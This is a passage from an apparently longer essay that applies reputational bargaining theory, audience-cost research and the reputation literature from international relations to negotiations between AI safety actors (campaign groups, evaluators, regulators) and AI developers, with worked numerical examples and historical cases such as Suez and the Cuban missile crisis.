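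When obstinate types are very rare on both sides, the outcome depends almost entirely on patience. If both chances in the patient-developer example were a tenth as large, at 2 percent and 0.5 percent, the probability that the safety actor would have to give way at once would rise from 0.11 to 0.72. Reputations that start very low take a long time to reach certainty, so how fast they grow matters more than where they start. Abreu and Gul show that if bargainers can also choose among many possible demands, each gets a share close to the other's impatience divided by their combined impatience. In this example, the safety actor would get about a third and the developer about two thirds.

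However, the developer may not know how patient the safety actor is. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 8*, describes a result by Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti about a bargainer who might be patient or impatient. When obstinate types are rare, the bargainer gets the share that a patient one would get, even if it is in a hurry. A safety actor could benefit from this if it keeps its deadlines private, but not if it has said publicly that disaster is two years away. Fanning and Wolitzky note that the result can fail if bargainers may delay their first offer, because a patient one can then prove its patience by waiting, which reveals that the others are impatient.

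These calculations depend on each side working out the other's strategy correctly. Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, assumed only that the opponent is rational and calculated how much of the surplus a bargainer could guarantee itself. The share is 30 percent if the bargainer has a 1 in 10 chance of being committed to its announced demand, and 13 percent if the chance is 1 in 1,000. To secure that share, the bargainer must demand it plus compensation for any delay. In an AI negotiation, this might mean asking for one extra test for every month the developer stalls.

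It is harder to relax Abreu and Gul's assumption that the demands a stubborn party might make are fixed in advance. Sanktjohanser (2025) let stubborn parties choose their own opening demand and found that, when stubbornness is rare, any feasible division can result. The figures above therefore illustrate how the forces work and are not forecasts of what a real group would get.

### When both sides have a reputation

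Suppose the developer also acquires a 20 percent reputation for never yielding. Neither party then gives way at the start, and each expects 40 percent of the benefit. At least a fifth of the benefit is lost in waiting, although they fail to agree only when both are truly obstinate, which happens 4 percent of the time. In this example, matching the safety actor's reputation takes away the safety actor's gain but leaves the developer with the same 40 percent it expected before.

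An upcoming outside event can make the waiting worse. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Fanning in which an event such as an election will change how much each side loses by resisting, and neither knows in which direction. Even when obstinate types are very rare, both sides often make incompatible demands and then wait for the event, each hoping that it will weaken the other. Some compromises would suit both sides, but a party that proposes one makes waiting safer for its opponent, so the opponent still waits. A stalemate over an AI bill in the months before an election may therefore be weak evidence of how principled either side is.

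Deadlines have a related effect. In another of Fanning's models, the parties must agree before a deadline whose date they don't know. Many agree at the start or close to the deadline, and few agree in between. A safety actor that has heard nothing for weeks could be about to win, or its opponent could be waiting for the end of the session.

### A developer that can go elsewhere

So far the developer has had no alternative to making a deal. In *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, Compte and Jehiel (2002) found that giving the parties such alternatives can completely cancel the effect of obstinacy.

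In the example with equal impatience, the two parties would split the benefit about equally if both were known to be flexible. If the developer gives in to a demand for 60 percent, it is left with 40 percent. Another institute might vouch for the developer's system on terms that leave the developer with 45 percent. This outside option would be better than conceding but worse than an ordinary settlement, as Compte and Jehiel's result requires.

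Pei explains why nobody then builds a reputation. A flexible developer will never concede to the demand for 60 percent, because leaving is better. A flexible safety actor knows this, so it gains nothing by pretending to be obstinate and instead asks for half, which it gets. Only a truly obstinate safety actor still demands 60 percent, so a developer that hears this demand knows the safety actor is obstinate and leaves immediately.

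A flexible safety actor therefore expects 50 percent instead of 55. A sincerely obstinate one loses much more. Before, it had a three in four chance of getting its 60 percent on the first day, but now its firmness leaves it marginalised. Compte and Jehiel reach a similar conclusion when only one party has an outside option, and when the option may become available only later. For example, a developer that expects a more accommodating evaluator to open next year may already refuse to give in to a stubborn one.

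By Muthoo's rule, an outside option worth 45 doesn't change the equal split between two bargainers who know each other to be flexible. But it is enough to make a reputation for obstinacy useless, so a safety actor can't dismiss an alternative supplier merely because the supplier is worse than a reasonable deal. A government with several possible suppliers, as the Pentagon had, needs only one whose terms it prefers to the safety actor's full demand.

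The result depends on how large the demand is. If the safety actor were known to insist on 52 percent, the developer would get 48 by conceding and 45 by leaving, so it would have no reason to leave. Fanning and Wolitzky therefore think Compte and Jehiel's criticism matters most when there are only a few, fairly aggressive kinds of obstinate bargainer. When bargainers can imitate many kinds, they tend to choose moderate demands that an outside option does not undermine. A safety actor could apply this by estimating how much the developer would lose by switching, and choosing red lines that would cause it a smaller loss.

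A safety actor will often misjudge developers' alternatives, since developers do not publish them. *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning, 2022) studies a seller who does not know how much a buyer values the good or how good the buyer's outside option is. When obstinacy is very rare, the buyer almost immediately accepts the seller's price or leaves, and some buyers leave even though a deal would have been better for both. A moderate safety actor can similarly lose its place in a negotiation by misjudging a developer's alternatives, even if it has no reputation for being difficult.

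Good alternatives on both sides do not necessarily help either side. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Atakan and Ekmekci of a large market in which anyone can leave a stubborn partner and quickly find another. Nobody gives way at the start, and if each side demands 60 percent, each would expect to get only 40. This is because if developers in general gave way early, a safety actor facing a stubborn one would leave to find a softer one, and would never accept 40 percent from anybody.

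Fanning and Wolitzky cite work by Ma showing that when a majority decides, a member with a weaker reputation for obstinacy may do better, because others include that member in more winning coalitions.

### Threatening to leave

A safety actor can also make a "take it or leave it" offer, which combines a refusal to concede with a threat to end the talks. Özyurt (2015), in *'Take it or Leave it' Offers*, modelled bargainers who can imitate people bound to carry out such threats. When one party can set a deadline this way, the model predicts a single, efficient deal, with bargaining power shifting towards the party that can influence the deadline.

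A developer has reason to meet an evaluator's deadline if a customer requires the evaluator's approval, but it can ignore the deadline if it is happy to see the evaluator leave.

Similar considerations apply to a safety actor's tone. *Building Reputation in a War of Attrition Game* (Özyurt, 2016) lets the parties choose between a hawkish tone, which makes backing down later more damaging, and a dovish one. If neither side can end the dispute with a damaging fight, such as a war or a strike, the hawkish tone never gives an advantage. Between otherwise similar parties, the dovish party does better because it builds its reputation faster. Tough talk makes each further week of the dispute hurt the talker more, much as impatience does in Abreu and Gul's model.

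If the parties can fight, a hawkish tone has a use. A party whose cost of backing down is rising will soon reach the point where it would rather fight, so its opponent has less time to decide. For two otherwise similar parties, one of which chooses its tone, Özyurt finds that being hawkish pays when

v / w > z / (1 − z),

where v is the value of the prize, w is the cost of a fight and z is the chance that a party is committed to holding out. If z is 20 percent, the prize must be worth more than a quarter of the cost of the fight. Employees who can stop work might therefore gain from tough language that would do nothing for an outside campaign group with no equivalent of a strike.

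### Going to an outside judge

Some disputes can be settled by a court, regulator or arbitrator. Ekmekci and Zhang (2024), in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*, found that access to outside resolution can hurt a safety actor.

In their model, each party's claim is either justified or unjustified, and only that party knows which. A justified party behaves like an obstinate type and also challenges its opponent whenever it gets the chance, which happens at random times. An unjustified party can bluff by issuing a challenge at any time. The opponent must then either give in or let a judge decide, who can tell whether the claims are justified.

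Not challenging also gives the other side information, which makes things harder for the challenger. Suppose a campaign group says that a developer has broken the law and that it is ready to sue. If the group has had several months to file a case and has not done so, the developer may reasonably conclude that the case is weak. Holding out for those months may therefore strengthen the group's reputation more slowly than it would if there were no court.

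The effect can also go the other way. If groups with weak cases tend to bluff before groups with strong cases get a chance to sue, a group that has made no threat looks more likely to have a strong case. Combining both effects, Ekmekci and Zhang find that the possibility of a challenge can help an unjustified challenger only if its initial reputation is neither very low nor very high. If challenging is expensive or responding is cheap, it may not help at any initial reputation. A large developer with its own legal department can respond cheaply, at least compared with the charity threatening to sue it.

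When justified claims are very rare, access to a judge never helps the challenger, and frequent access hurts it. If chances to challenge arrive at a higher rate than the challenger's discount rate, the outcome is the same as if the challenger discounted the future at that higher rate. For example, a safety actor and its opponent who both discount at 10 percent a month would otherwise get half each. If the safety actor's chances to sue arrived at a rate of 20 percent a month, its share would fall to a third.

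This applies to safety actors whose claims a court would probably reject. A regulator with strong evidence, by contrast, can win in court. But even a regulator should be careful about threatening legal action it does not intend to take, since developers will notice when it doesn't follow through.

A mediator, who can suggest a settlement but not impose one, may do more good. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Fanning in which a mediator asks each side privately whether it would accept a particular deal, and announces the deal only if both say yes. For this to help, the mediator must sometimes stay silent even when both have agreed. Otherwise a flexible party that heard no announcement would know that its opponent had refused, and each side could safely hide its flexibility to learn about the other. A safety actor that cares about its reputation for firmness could use such a mediator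 to accept a compromise without first offering one publicly.

### Obstinacy in the laboratory

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer tested the main idea in an experiment that Fanning and Wolitzky summarise. Two bargainers each made an opening demand at the same time. If the demands were incompatible, the bargainers could not change them, and the contest continued in real time until one conceded. The experiment closely follows the game Abreu and Gul analysed.

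The experimenters used computers as obstinate types that always insisted on a fixed demand. In some sessions, subjects could not tell whether they faced one of these computers or another person. In a control treatment, they always faced another person. Because the experimenters decided who might meet a computer, the comparison avoids the problem that real groups choose when to stand firm.

Subjects made the computer's demand more often when their opponent might mistake them for the computer. This is the theory's central prediction, and it suggests that people understand the advantage of passing for someone who never yields. However, many subjects who could have imitated the computer still asked for an equal split. Disputes also lasted longer than Abreu and Gul's model predicts, which made pretending to be obstinate more wasteful.

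One reason for the equal splits may be that people are most stubborn about demands they think are fair. In an older experiment by Roth and Malouf, pairs of subjects divided the chance of winning a prize. When the prize was the same for both, they always split the chance equally. When it was worth three times as much to one of them, agreements clustered around either an equal chance for each or a 75 percent chance for the subject with the smaller prize, which made their expected winnings equal. The pairs that agreed did so shortly before the deadline, and some never agreed. A safety actor that can present its demand as fair may therefore find it easier to convince others that it will hold out.

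Heggedal and colleagues tested Compte and Jehiel's prediction by adding outside options to Embrey and colleagues' design. As predicted, fewer subjects imitated the aggressive computer when their opponent could leave. But bargaining became no more efficient, because subjects took the outside option too often. If developers behave like these subjects, some will leave a negotiation even though the safety actor would have settled.

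## Does taking a stand in public make it more believable?

Özyurt's bargainers could choose a tone that made backing down more damaging, but in practice tough words only have that effect if someone punishes the speaker for retreating, most likely the speaker's own supporters. These punishments are called audience costs. A campaign leader risks them when she makes a pledge to her members, as does a prime minister who threatens war in front of voters. James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) used audience costs to explain why anyone believes a public threat, and the idea then became central to the study of crises between states.

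### How a public threat separates the resolved from the bluffers

Suppose two leaders each want a concession from a hostile neighbour, worth 10 to either of them. If the neighbour refuses, fighting would leave the first leader 2 better off than giving up, and the second 12 worse off. The neighbour is as likely to refuse as to comply. If leaders can withdraw a threat without penalty, both will threaten, since even the second gains 10 half the time and can otherwise drop the matter. The neighbour therefore can't tell from a threat which leader it faces.

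Now suppose that a leader who backs down after a public threat loses 15 at home. If the neighbour refused, the second leader would fight, because he would lose 12 by fighting and 15 by backing down. A threat would give him equal chances of gaining 10 or losing 12, an average loss of 1, so he makes no threat. The first leader still expects to gain 6 by threatening. A neighbour who hears a public threat can therefore infer that the leader would fight.

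The same penalty can trap a leader who has misjudged the neighbour. If the second leader thinks the chance of refusal is only one in four, he expects to gain 4.5 and makes his threat. If the neighbour then refuses, he goes to war over something he would have given up before he made the threat. If both governments make public threats before either learns how determined the other is, neither may be able to back down.

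Fearon's full model is a war of attrition, like Abreu and Gul's, in which the penalty for backing down rises as the public confrontation goes on. Özyurt (2014) works through a simple case in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, in which each side knows the other is flexible. Suppose a war would do each side 10 units of harm, and the penalty for backing down rises by 2 units a week for one side and 1 unit a week for the other. After five weeks, the first side would rather fight than retreat. The second side would not reach that point for ten weeks, so it would have to give way in week five. Because it can foresee this, it gives way on the first day, when there is still no penalty for retreating.

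In Fearon's model, military strength has no direct effect on who yields once a crisis has begun, because both sides took it into account beforehand. The side whose supporters would punish a retreat more is less likely to yield. Fearon expected this to favour democracies, where voters can remove a leader.

A steeply rising penalty can also hurt the side that faces it when there is a fair chance that either side will truly never yield, as a hawkish tone can in Özyurt's later paper. But if both sides' penalties rise at the same rate, the side whose penalty starts higher always has the advantage. A campaign group might therefore do better by making one clear pledge that would be embarrassing to break even on the first day than by raising the stakes every week.

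A leader can also show resolve by spending money in advance, for example on mobilising troops. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) calls this sinking costs. It finds that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. For a safety actor, sinking costs might mean hiring lawyers before threatening to sue. This has the advantage of not depending on an audience, because the money is gone whether or not anybody would punish a retreat.

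### Do audiences punish empty threats?

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, provided the first direct evidence that audience costs exist. Tomz surveyed the American public about an imaginary crisis in which one country invades another. Some respondents read that the president stayed out. Others read that the president threatened to drive the invaders out and then did nothing. The invasion succeeded in both versions, so only the empty threat differed. About half of respondents disapproved of the president who made the threat, while about a third disapproved of the president who stayed out, a gap of 16 percentage points. The penalty increased with the level of escalation, and politically active people reacted especially strongly.

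Snyder and Borghard (2011) report in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that respondents who disapproved tended to mention the president's inconsistency, lost credibility or general incompetence. But Snyder and Borghard doubt that the result carries over to real politics, because a short survey story draws attention to the broken threat in a way that news coverage may not. Trager argues in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* that a gap of 16 points can't show whether a president would feel forced to fight, since an unpopular war might reduce support even more. Trager ran two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval after every outcome of a crisis, including war.

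Another problem is that Tomz's two presidents differed in two ways. One broke his word, but he had also threatened force, which some people dislike whatever happens next. Kertzer and Brutger (2016) separated these reasons for disapproval in *Decomposing Audience Costs*. They call the penalty for threatening force a belligerence cost, and the penalty for failing to act on the threat an inconsistency cost.

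Separating the cost of making a threat from the cost of breaking it requires a third president, who makes the threat and carries it out. Suppose 60 percent of people approve of a president who stays out, 52 percent of one who threatens and then fights, and 40 percent of one who threatens and backs down. Comparing only the president who stays out with the one who backs down gives an audience cost of 20 points, but 8 of those points come from making the threat and only 12 from breaking it. Kertzer and Brutger concluded that the earlier experiments may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency, and that the balance between the two costs varies considerably between audiences.

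The difference matters because only the inconsistency cost gives a leader a reason to follow through. A campaign leader whose members dislike ultimatums incurs the belligerence cost as soon as she issues one, and she can't undo it by keeping her word. A developer that knows how her members feel has reason to doubt that she will issue an ultimatum, but no extra reason to believe one she has issued.

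Later work has also questioned how much people care about consistency. *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) found that the scenarios in earlier surveys had failed to separate different reasons for punishing a leader. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* repeated a 2015 experiment about presidents who broke either a threat to intervene or a promise to stay out. It concluded that the importance of inconsistency may be overstated or may depend on the time and context.

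Leaders who back down can also explain why. In a 2012 study, Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz gave Americans stories in which a president backed down and said new information had made this wise. Snyder and Borghard, describing an early version of the study, write that audience costs "shrink dramatically" when the president can shape how the public sees the crisis. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, an experiment on political polarisation, found that a justification reduced the penalty for backing down even among supporters of the other party.

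This helps a leader who needs to retreat, but it weakens the original threat because an opponent can foresee the excuse. The problem is probably worse in AI than in most fields. A developer that has promised never to release a system without an outside audit can nearly always point to something new, such as a rival's launch or a better internal test, to justify breaking that promise.

### What happened in real crises

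Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in the post-1945 crises that should have suited the theory best. They found no clear case in which the public opposed using force, the leader threatened it anyway, and the public then punished the leader for not using it. Such a case would have been the decisive evidence.

The Suez crisis was the nearest thing to a clean test. On 30 October 1956, after Israel invaded Egypt, Britain and France gave the two sides twelve hours to pull back from the Suez Canal and demanded that Egypt let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Egypt refused, so Britain and France bombed its airfields and landed a small force, but they stopped within days when the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, had failed to carry out a very public ultimatum, yet 53 percent of British respondents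 agreed with his handling of the crisis just after the ceasefire. He resigned for health reasons in January 1957, and his party increased its majority at the next election. More voters had opposed military action than supported it, so few minded when it stopped.

British public opinion also made Eden's threat less believable to Egypt. Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, saw film of a mass anti-war rally in London and dropped his plan to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war. Eden depended on voters, and Nasser could see that many of them opposed using force.

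Jimmy Carter, by contrast, suffered for his handling of the Iran hostage crisis. In April 1980 he said that military action was the only next step he could see if new sanctions failed to free the American diplomats held in Tehran. A rescue mission failed a week later, no other military action followed, and in June 74 percent of respondents rated his handling of the crisis negatively. But 58 percent had already wanted stronger action in January, before he made that threat. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints about a gap between his threats and his actions, but they admit that pollsters never asked about it, so the lack of complaints is weaker evidence than it first appears.

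The Cuban missile crisis comes closer to what Fearon described. President Kennedy had warned in September 1962 that Soviet missiles in Cuba would raise the gravest issues, and he privately regretted the warning once the missiles were there. He and his brother agreed that Congress would have impeached him if he had done nothing. But 70 percent of Americans had wanted tougher measures against Cuba before they learned of the missiles, and Kennedy had issued the warning largely to satisfy them. It is hard to tell how much of his fear of impeachment came from the warning and how much from the public mood that had prompted it.

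Leaders seldom commit themselves as firmly as Schelling recommended. Snyder and Borghard cite a study of twentieth-century crises by Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who found no case in which a threat committed a leader to something he was not already committed to. Leaders usually threatened "grave consequences" without saying what these would be or when they would come, which left them free to argue later that they had kept their word.

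The historian Marc Trachtenberg reached similar conclusions in 2012 after studying great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. According to Slantchev's summary in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences* (2012), Trachtenberg argues that democratic leaders prefer not to tie their hands, that opponents ignore them when they do, and that other factors explain the outcomes better.

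Downes and Sechser (2012), in *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, looked at a new set of cases in which one state had actually threatened another, and found that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than other states' threats. Several earlier studies had seemed to support Fearon by finding that democracies won more of their disputes, but Downes and Sechser found that the data behind those studies contained few threats of any kind, and few successful ones by democracies.

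### The defence of audience costs

Defenders of audience costs reply that the evidence is missing because the mechanism works. If backing down would be very damaging, sensible leaders won't make threats they might have to abandon, so historians will rarely see a leader punished for it. Snyder and Borghard accept that this could hide some cases, but they point out that leaders sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that historians can observe what happens to those leaders.

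Slantchev replies that Trachtenberg's first two claims don't fit together. If leaders avoid public threats because these would make it harder to back down, then backing down after one must harm them. It would then be odd for opponents to ignore a leader who makes a public threat anyway. Slantchev also finds evidence for audience costs in Trachtenberg's own cases. During a dispute with France over Morocco in 1911, the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Waechter, deliberately stirred up nationalist feeling. The German government then suffered heavy political damage at home because it accepted what the public saw as a humiliating defeat.

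Slantchev also thinks that Fearon's critics attack a claim the original theory does not depend on. Fearon's model describes what follows if one side faces higher audience costs. The idea that democracies face these higher costs was only a working hypothesis, so Downes and Sechser's result counts against that hypothesis but not against the model.

*Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* takes a similar approach, estimating each country's audience costs separately instead of using democracy as a stand-in. Countries with higher costs start more disputes because they expect to stand firm and make the other side back down. But they also discourage opponents from starting disputes with them, and this effect is large enough that raising audience costs everywhere would lead to more peace. A sceptic could object that these estimates assume governments reason about one another's audiences as Fearon's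 model requires, which Snyder and Borghard dispute.

Slantchev argues persuasively that audience costs exist, but Snyder and Borghard have better evidence about their size. Audiences care more about what a leader does than about whether it matches what the leader said. If a campaign group's members badly want independent audits, they will probably punish a leader who gives up on audits, whether or not she promised to insist on them. Her public vow then adds little to the pressure on her, and its main use may be to draw the other side's attention to what her members want.

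The speaker also has to be able to follow through. In a book on statements of resolve, Roseanne McManus found that they influence adversaries most when leaders have the military strength and the political support at home to act on them. Similarly, a threat to sue is more believable from a group that has lawyers and a board willing to pay them.

### Why a private threat can work better

Slantchev lists five assumptions behind Fearon's result. One is that making a threat does not make giving in worse for the other side. This is doubtful, because the other side has an audience too, and a company that gives in to a public ultimatum may look weak to its investors and invite further demands. Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) drops this assumption and models a crisis in which both sides face an audience at home.

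Suppose a campaign group wants a developer to delay a release. The developer would lose 4 units from the delay and 10 from a campaign. If the group makes its threat in public, the developer is certain that the group will campaign unless the release is delayed. But giving way in public would also damage the developer's reputation, a further loss of 7 that brings the total to 11, so it prefers to face the campaign. If the group makes the same threat in a private letter, the developer might think there is only a 60 percent chance that the group is serious. The developer's expected loss from the campaign is then 6, but it would still lose only 4 from a quiet delay, so it gives way.

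Kurizaki finds that a private threat of limited credibility can be as compelling as a fully credible public one, because secrecy lets the target give in without being punished at home. The argument is strongest when backing down publicly would badly embarrass the target. A government department that has publicly demanded terms from a supplier, as the Pentagon did from Anthropic, will find it hard to accept less in public.

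Kennedy needed this kind of protection in 1962. He kept the Turkish part of the Cuban deal secret because he feared an open trade would make allies see the United States as an unreliable protector. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly asked for the trade. One of his aides later recalled that nobody in Moscow had realised this would make it harder for the White House to agree.

Schelling's house buyer had to make his bet visible because his word alone would not have convinced the seller. But Trager argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a private threat can also be informative, because it puts the rest of the relationship at risk. A government that receives one may start to treat the sender as hostile on other matters, so a sender who cares little about the issue has a reason not to make the threat. On this reasoning, a developer should take a private threat more seriously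 from an evaluator it works with every week than from a campaign group that has no relationship to lose.

Public statements are also harder to interpret, because leaders make so many of them for so many audiences. Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, used statistical text analysis on more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. They found that Soviet private statements changed the White House's view of Soviet resolve more than public statements did, and that actions changed it more than either. The study covers only one crisis, but it uses what officials wrote at the time, which is better evidence than a survey about a hypothetical president.

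Sometimes the demand behind a threat matters more than whether the threat is public. Carter warned Iran early on, sometimes in private, that harming the hostages or putting them on trial would have extremely grave consequences, and these warnings seem to have worked. His later public threats failed to get the hostages released. Snyder and Borghard attribute the difference to the demands, since Iran could meet the first by doing nothing but the second only by visibly giving in. A safety actor may likewise find it easier to talk a developer out of a planned use of its system than to make the developer withdraw a use it has already announced.

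Secrecy also has risks. According to an event report from Tufts University, private talks can widen the range of possible agreements, but if they stay private too long, the people who have to approve the deal may feel blindsided. One party may also leak a true or false account of the talks. A campaign leader who has negotiated quietly for six months may therefore return with a good deal that her members reject. Still, starting in private lets her go public later, whereas a developer that has lost face in public can't regain it by making the talks private.

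### Whether a safety actor has an audience

A safety actor faces audience costs only if its supporters notice when it backs down, care about it, and can punish it.

The public can find it hard to tell when a leader has backed down. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that the theory implicitly requires a free press, because the public otherwise has no reliable way to learn whether a leader's policy has succeeded. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, considers two ways for citizens to find out. They can listen to the leader and the opposition, who both have political motives, or to the media, which may be biased or mistaken. Most members of a campaign group hear about its negotiations from the group itself, so its leader can describe a retreat as a victory. Rival groups can act as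 the opposition, and a leader's pledge is more believable if rivals would publicise every concession than if the movement never criticises its own. An evaluator that works under a confidentiality agreement has almost no audience, because outsiders don't know what it asked for or what it accepted.

Whether an actor's audience cares if it backs down from a public stand depends mostly on why they support it. Members who joined a group to get a particular law will mind if it settles for less. Customers who chose a developer for its prices or the quality of its models may not mind if it drops a red line, even if they read about it. Employees who joined the developer because of its safety policy probably would mind.

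Some audiences are also better able than others to punish a retreat. Donors can stop giving, employees can resign, and voters can remove an elected attorney general. Appointed regulators have less to fear from the public, although the politicians who appointed them may want the dispute to end. Some safety actors depend on a single large funder, which can punish a retreat severely but can also order one. A developer that knows this may prefer to negotiate with the funder, just as Schelling's seller could go to the third party who held the bet.

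Even a supporter base that meets all these conditions gives no leverage if the other side misreads it. People tend to think an opponent is more united than it is, and to attribute its behaviour to character rather than outside pressure. A developer may therefore mistake a campaign leader's firmness for personal stubbornness and wait for her to calm down, even though her members would remove her if she gave way. She could correct this by letting the members vote on her minimum terms before the talks and publishing the result. But a close vote would show the developer that her members were divided, as the film from London showed Nasser that the British were.

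## Do opponents remember who stood firm?

A safety actor usually bargains many times, with several developers or with the same developer over successive releases. Holding out against one developer might be worthwhile even at a loss if the others hear about it and become easier to deal with. This works only if opponents draw conclusions from a party's past behavior, and political scientists have argued since the 1990s about whether they do.

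### Why fight at a loss?

The economist Reinhard Selten posed the problem in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A chain has branches in many towns, and in one town after another a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If one opens, the chain can share the market or start a price war. Suppose the chain gains 2 units in a town without a rival, gains nothing in a shared town, and loses 1 unit in a price war. A rival gains half a unit if the chain shares the market and loses half a unit in a price war.

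In Selten's game, a chain store faces a potential rival in each of several towns, one town at a time. In the last town, the chain has no later rivals to frighten off, so it will share the market. Fighting in the town before it can't change that, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies in each earlier town, so every rival opens a shop and the chain never fights. Selten called this a paradox because common sense suggests fighting the first rival to frighten off the rest, and he did not expect well-informed people to share every time.

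Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the paradox by making rivals slightly unsure of the chain owner's motives. Suppose the rivals think there is a 10 percent chance that the owner enjoys price wars and, like an obstinate type, will always fight. An ordinary owner can then gain by pretending to be that kind of owner.

A rival opens a shop only if it thinks the chance of a price war is below 50 percent. In the last town, only a true fighter would start one, so the rival stays out if its suspicion that the owner is a true fighter is above 50 percent. One town earlier, an ordinary owner may also fight, to deter the last rival. He can't do this every time, because the last rival would then learn nothing from a fight. He fights just often enough for a fight to raise the suspicion to 50 percent, which makes the total chance of a fight twice the initial suspicion.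 A suspicion above 25 percent therefore keeps this rival out. The threshold halves again with each extra town, to 12.5 percent with three towns left and 6.25 percent with four.

If there are twenty towns and rivals see a 10 percent chance that the chain will always fight, the first seventeen rivals stay out. Even a chance of one in a thousand keeps rivals away while more than ten towns remain. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, also found that fighting early rivals can be rational because it deters later ones.

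A regulator that oversees twenty developers and loses money on every lawsuit is in the same position as the chain store in Kreps and Wilson's model, which loses money whenever it fights a new rival. Developers might comply because they suspect the regulator of suing on principle. The regulator may not even have to hide its small budget. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the point that rivals can stay out of the market even when each of them knows the chain isn't committed to fighting, as long as they aren't sure the others know it.

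In this model, an owner loses his reputation with one peaceful response, because it proves that he is not a fighter, and from then on every rival moves in. Fighting also means accepting a loss now for a gain later, so it suits only owners who care enough about later rounds. With the payoffs above, an ordinary owner gives in to the first rival if he values the next town less than a third as much as the present one. This puts safety actors who think disaster is close at a further disadvantage.

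Kreps and Wilson also considered a chain store that faces the same rival repeatedly, where either side might be one that never backs down. Both sides then have a reputation to protect, and the contest becomes a game of chicken. A campaign group that confronts one large developer over every release is probably closer to this case than to the regulator's.

### The sceptics

This assumes that rivals learn from watching earlier fights. Several political scientists looked for such learning in records of real crises and found surprisingly little.

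Jonathan Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) examined three crises that preceded the First World War, over Morocco in 1905–06, Bosnia in 1908–09 and Morocco again in 1911. Mercer argues from psychology that people tend to blame an opponent's character for behaviour they dislike and attribute behaviour they welcome to circumstances. When an adversary backs down, its opponents credit the situation and expect it to fight next time. When it stands firm, they conclude that it is stubborn. An adversary can therefore earn a reputation for resolve but hardly ever one for weakness. Allies dislike a partner's retreat, so they blame that on its character and attribute its firmness to circumstances. If Mercer is right, a campaign group that settles with a developer loses little standing with the developer but a good deal with other campaigners.

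In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Daryl Press studied how German leaders judged Britain and France in the 1930s and how American officials judged the Soviet Union during the Cold War. He found no evidence that either group predicted an opponent's behaviour from its record of backing down. They judged a threat by whether the opponent had the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. Ted Hopf reported in 1994 that Soviet leaders did not use American behaviour in less important regions to predict what the United States would do in Europe or East Asia. On this evidence, refusing a decent offer today to look firm would not help a safety actor in next year's negotiations.

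### What happens to states that back down

*Revisiting Reputation* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2015) argues that sceptics were wrong to look for reputation's effects in what officials say during a crisis. When a state backs down, others may conclude that it cares little about the issue or fears the losses from fighting. By the next crisis, this conclusion is already part of their estimate of the state's interests, and nobody needs to mention where it came from. Officials also talk mostly about new information during a crisis, such as troop movements. The influence of past behaviour should be easier to see earlier, when a government is deciding whether to start a dispute.

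The Falklands War is one example. Anthony Eden's retreat from Suez in 1956 did him little harm with British voters, but people in Buenos Aires still remembered it a quarter of a century later. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, thought that Britain had made deals over its colonies ever since Suez instead of using force, most recently in Rhodesia. Argentina invaded the islands in 1982, wrongly believing that Britain would not fight for them. A historian who read only the records from after the invasion would find no direct evidence that Britain's reputation had mattered.

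Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo then tested the idea on 2,332 militarised incidents between 1816 and 2001. They gave a state a bad mark if it yielded in a dispute without using force, and let the mark fade to nothing over ten years. They counted how often other states started new disputes with it. A state that had yielded the year before was more than two and a half times as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. Part of this gap arose because some states are involved in more disputes, which gives them more chances to yield and to attract a challenge. After allowing for that, the risk still more than doubled.

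The effect was weaker among onlookers. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left out the state that had won the earlier concession, backing down was associated with about a 60 percent higher risk of a challenge. The effect also depended heavily on the issue. A state that had backed down over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Backing down over something else had a much smaller effect on territorial challenges, which could have been due to chance.

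Standing firm also seemed to deter challenges. States with no military victory in the past ten years were 50 percent more likely to face a challenge than states that had won a war or smaller fight the year before. This evidence is weaker, because the result appears only after adjusting for how many disputes a state gets into, and because a victory shows strength as well as resolve.

This evidence is observational, so the same trouble that made a state yield may also have attracted its later challengers. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo still found the pattern when they compared each pair of states only with itself at other times. That rules out lasting differences between countries as the explanation, but not a recent decline that their measures of power missed. Still, Press's method could easily have missed an effect of this kind, because whether someone said "I told you so" in cabinet minutes is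 a poor test of whether anyone learned anything.

In a debate on the foreign-policy website War on the Rocks, a critic accepted that a state's record probably influences its adversaries, but denied that the United States must therefore intervene in one country to coerce another. A state's record on one issue has only a weak effect on other issues, which gives that objection some support. If a safety actor gives way on outside audits, it will probably face more pressure on audits, but this need not weaken its separate position on surveillance.

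Defending a reputation in every dispute can also do more harm than good. Treisman (2004) argues that Habsburg Spain sped up its decline by fighting to demonstrate resolve whatever the losses, and that appeasement often seems to work better. He adds that if every kind of state appeases, none of them loses face by doing it. A small research institute that has to choose its disputes may also avoid losing face when it concedes, because people expect it to let most of them go.

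### Leaders, institutions and first impressions

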